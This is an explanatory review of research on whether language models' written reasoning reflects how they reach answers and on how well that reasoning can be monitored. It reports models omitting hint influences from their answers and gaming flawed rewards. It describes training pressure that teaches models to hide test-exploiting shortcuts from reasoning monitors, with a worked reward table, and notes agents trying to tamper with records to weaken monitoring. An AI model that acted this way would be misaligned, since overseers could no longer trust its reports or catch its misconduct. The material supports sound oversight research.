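Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an expert, and found that these shifted models' answers without appearing in the reasoning.

Anthropic's 2025 study tested six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

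Young extended the test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. Models acknowledged a professor's opinion 53.9% of the time, but a hint about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time.

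These rates are less precise than they look because they depend on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young applied three automatic scoring methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. When the hint was the professor's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. Some of the difference between Young's results and Anthropic's may therefore come from the scoring.

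Tests that use wrong hints may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions a wrong hint because it conflicts with the model's working, while a helpful hint fits in without needing comment. If so, models may be least likely to disclose the influences that lead them to right answers.

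### Mentioned in the reasoning, missing from the answer

Many reasoning models produce two texts, the reasoning and a shorter answer for the user. Young searched both texts for keywords linked to the hints, such as "professor" or "leaked". About 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained such a keyword, compared with 28.6% of the answers.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, then sorted 10,506 cases by where the keywords appeared.

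| Keyword in the reasoning | Keyword in the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% |
| No | No | 11.8% |

An auditor who reads only the answers would miss most of the mentions. The most extreme case was OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, where 93.0% of the reasoning texts contained a keyword but none of the 819 answers did.

*Lie to Me* suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their output. Keyword counts can't establish this, because the same keyword can appear in both "I will use the leaked answer" and "I should ignore the leaked answer", and a model can acknowledge a hint without using any of the keywords.

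Length matters too. The keywords include ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "consistent", and the reasoning is typically thousands of tokens long. Suppose that one of these words turns up by accident once in every 1,000 words. The chance of finding it at least once in a text of n words is

1 − 0.999^n

This gives 95% for 3,000 words of reasoning and 10% for a 100-word answer, so a word unrelated to the hint could produce a larger gap than Young found.

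However, chance keyword matches can't explain the whole gap. For hints that presented the answer as improperly obtained, the keywords were "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", which rarely come up in exam questions. In 62.7% of those cases, the reasoning contained one of these words but the answer didn't.

Young's second study includes every case in which the model chose the hinted wrong option, whether or not the hint changed its answer. Some of the 11.8% in the "neither" row may therefore be ordinary mistakes, with no influence from the hint to acknowledge.

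A model can also acknowledge a hint in its reasoning but leave it out of its answer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in the first study, but in the second, 92.5% of its cases had a keyword only in the reasoning. Its reasoning is useful to an auditor who has access to it, but a user who reads only the answers would learn almost nothing about the hint.

### How a model added 36 and 59

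An explanation given after the answer can be wrong even when nobody has planted a hint. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They broke its activations into components and worked out which influenced which others.

The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum, and the other calculated that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. If the estimate was between 88 and 97, for example, combining the two results gives 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

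When asked how it added 36 and 59, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't what the researchers found in the activations. The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to do addition separately.

The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the text couldn't have contributed to the sum. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the one", it could have read that text and used the carried one. The example is strong evidence against trusting explanations written after an answer, but weaker evidence against trusting reasoning written before it.

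### Altering the steps

Researchers can test whether a model uses its written steps by changing them. Lanham, Chen and colleagues did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter language model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one test, they cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there.

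One problem says that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. It asks what share of the population has at least four. The model correctly multiplied 0.3 by 0.24 to get 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in the reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the altered step and got 6%, which wasn't an option, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. It followed its written reasoning even though the question still gave the figure as 24%.

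The table shows four of the eight sets. The last two columns give the approximate share of answers that changed, averaged over the points where the researchers intervened.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Changed after cutting | Changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
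| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 71% | 66% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Easy science (ARC Easy) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On algebra questions, the model's answer after full reasoning differed from its answer with no reasoning more than 60% of the time. On easy science questions, the two differed less than 10% of the time, so the model had usually settled on an answer before it wrote anything. An auditor therefore can't treat the science explanations as the cause of the answers. The explanations may still be true, since the model may have recalled the right answer and then explained it correctly.

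A model can use its written reasoning without benefiting much from it. On the logic questions, writing out the reasoning barely improved accuracy, but altering the text still changed many answers.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether written steps help only by giving a model more time to compute. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no gain in accuracy. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to performance, which is evidence against information being hidden in the specific wording. These results are good reasons to think that the model used the ordinary meaning of the text to solve algebra problems, at least for a 2023 model whose reasoning averaged four sentences.

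In longer reasoning, a step's influence on the answer may also depend on its position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes tests that corrupt a step at different positions and discard everything after it. Young's review of such work reports that steps affect the answer less after about 70% to 85% of the way through. An auditor who reads only the end of a long chain of thought may therefore be reading the steps that affected the answer least.

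### Harder problems without written steps

Some tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning, which is the best reason to expect that reasoning to be informative. If the model fails without written steps and succeeds with them, the steps probably contain something it needed. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends monitoring such reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warns that the opportunity to do so may be fragile.

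In December 2026, AISI reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model AISI had tested managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these findings, that some changes came faster than AISI had anticipated.

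The result shows that more tasks now resemble the easy science questions, where GPT-6 Astra doesn't depend on its written steps. A problem that models once had to work through in writing may no longer require it. The result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra hides its reasoning in ordinary use.

OpenAI has found a related decline. The Stack quotes the company's documentation for GPT-6 Astra as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored, compared with earlier models. But 凤凰网科技 reports that when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning was still transparent.

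OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) looks for causes in training. It studies two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling the content of that reasoning. OpenAI describes both as imperfect stand-ins for how well monitoring works.

The ability to solve problems without writing improved as the base model's perplexity fell. The base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how poorly it predicts new text:

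perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If p is always 1/8, the perplexity is 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Developers want low perplexity because it generally makes a model more capable. They can therefore make its reasoning less informative without ever rewarding it for concealment.

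Some changes to a network's architecture also help it reason without writing. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly. Each extra pass allows more computation between written tokens, which monitoring the text can't detect.

Findings on how well models can control their reasoning are less consistent. In March 2026, OpenAI found that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about what their reasoning should contain, and that more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. The November study found that reinforcement learning and training data written by other models can increase this control, so the kind of training probably matters as well as the amount. AISI also found in its tests that recent models were better at leaving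 out specified content, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

The ability also differs between developers. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its reasoning than any model current in October 2026. Nobody noticed at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

### Rewarding reasoning for looking good

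Developers could try to remove worrying reasoning by penalising it in training, but a model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing less about what it does.

Suppose a coding model earns 1 point when its program passes a set of tests. An honest attempt passes half the time, while a shortcut that exploits a flaw in the tests always passes. The developer then takes away 0.6 points whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

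| Behaviour | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The developer meant the penalty to reduce shortcuts, but under it the model earns the most reward by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its written reasoning. This earns twice as much as doing the work honestly. Without the penalty, the model would gain nothing by leaving the shortcut out.

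Google saw this effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the safety documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that signs of such shortcuts rose by 26% during the run, while words associated with them became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so a monitor that caught every mention would have gone from finding about 89% of the shortcuts to 64%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

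The Decoder reports that OpenAI has committed not to train the reasoning of its leading models directly, because even rewarding that reasoning for being short or readable could stop it from reflecting how the model reaches its answers.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward isn't always enough, though. Yan and Hewitt trained three open models on three tasks, using rewards that depended only on the final output. In one task, the prompt set a word limit but the reward favoured exceeding it. The trained models always exceeded the limit, sometimes by a factor of three, while their reasoning was mostly about staying within it. Across the three tasks, a language model that read the reasoning flagged only 18% of the outputs that exploited a flawed reward.

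Nobody had penalised these models for mentioning the reward. Their prompts contained the word limit but no description of what training rewarded, so their reasoning followed the prompt even though their output followed the habit learned in training. Yan and Hewitt improved detection by having another language model guess what the reward favoured and adding its guess to the prompts during training. The real goal, such as producing a faulty program, then often appeared in the reasoning.

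Training on the reasoning can also help if it rewards reasoning that makes the model's output easier to predict. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, do this using mutual information, the quantity behind the leakage scores for concept bottlenecks. Their reward doesn't depend on whether the reasoning looks safe, so replacing an incriminating sentence with a reassuring one that doesn't match the model's behaviour earns no extra reward. The method made reasoning more useful to monitors in three models where earlier training had degraded it, and also in models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

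Mutual information is symmetric, however, so it doesn't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from reasoning written to fit an answer the model had already reached. Bakker and Anwar report that their training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is encouraging. A monitor that only needs to predict an unsafe output can use either kind of reasoning. To find out what caused the output, an investigator would still have to alter the reasoning steps and see whether the answer changes.
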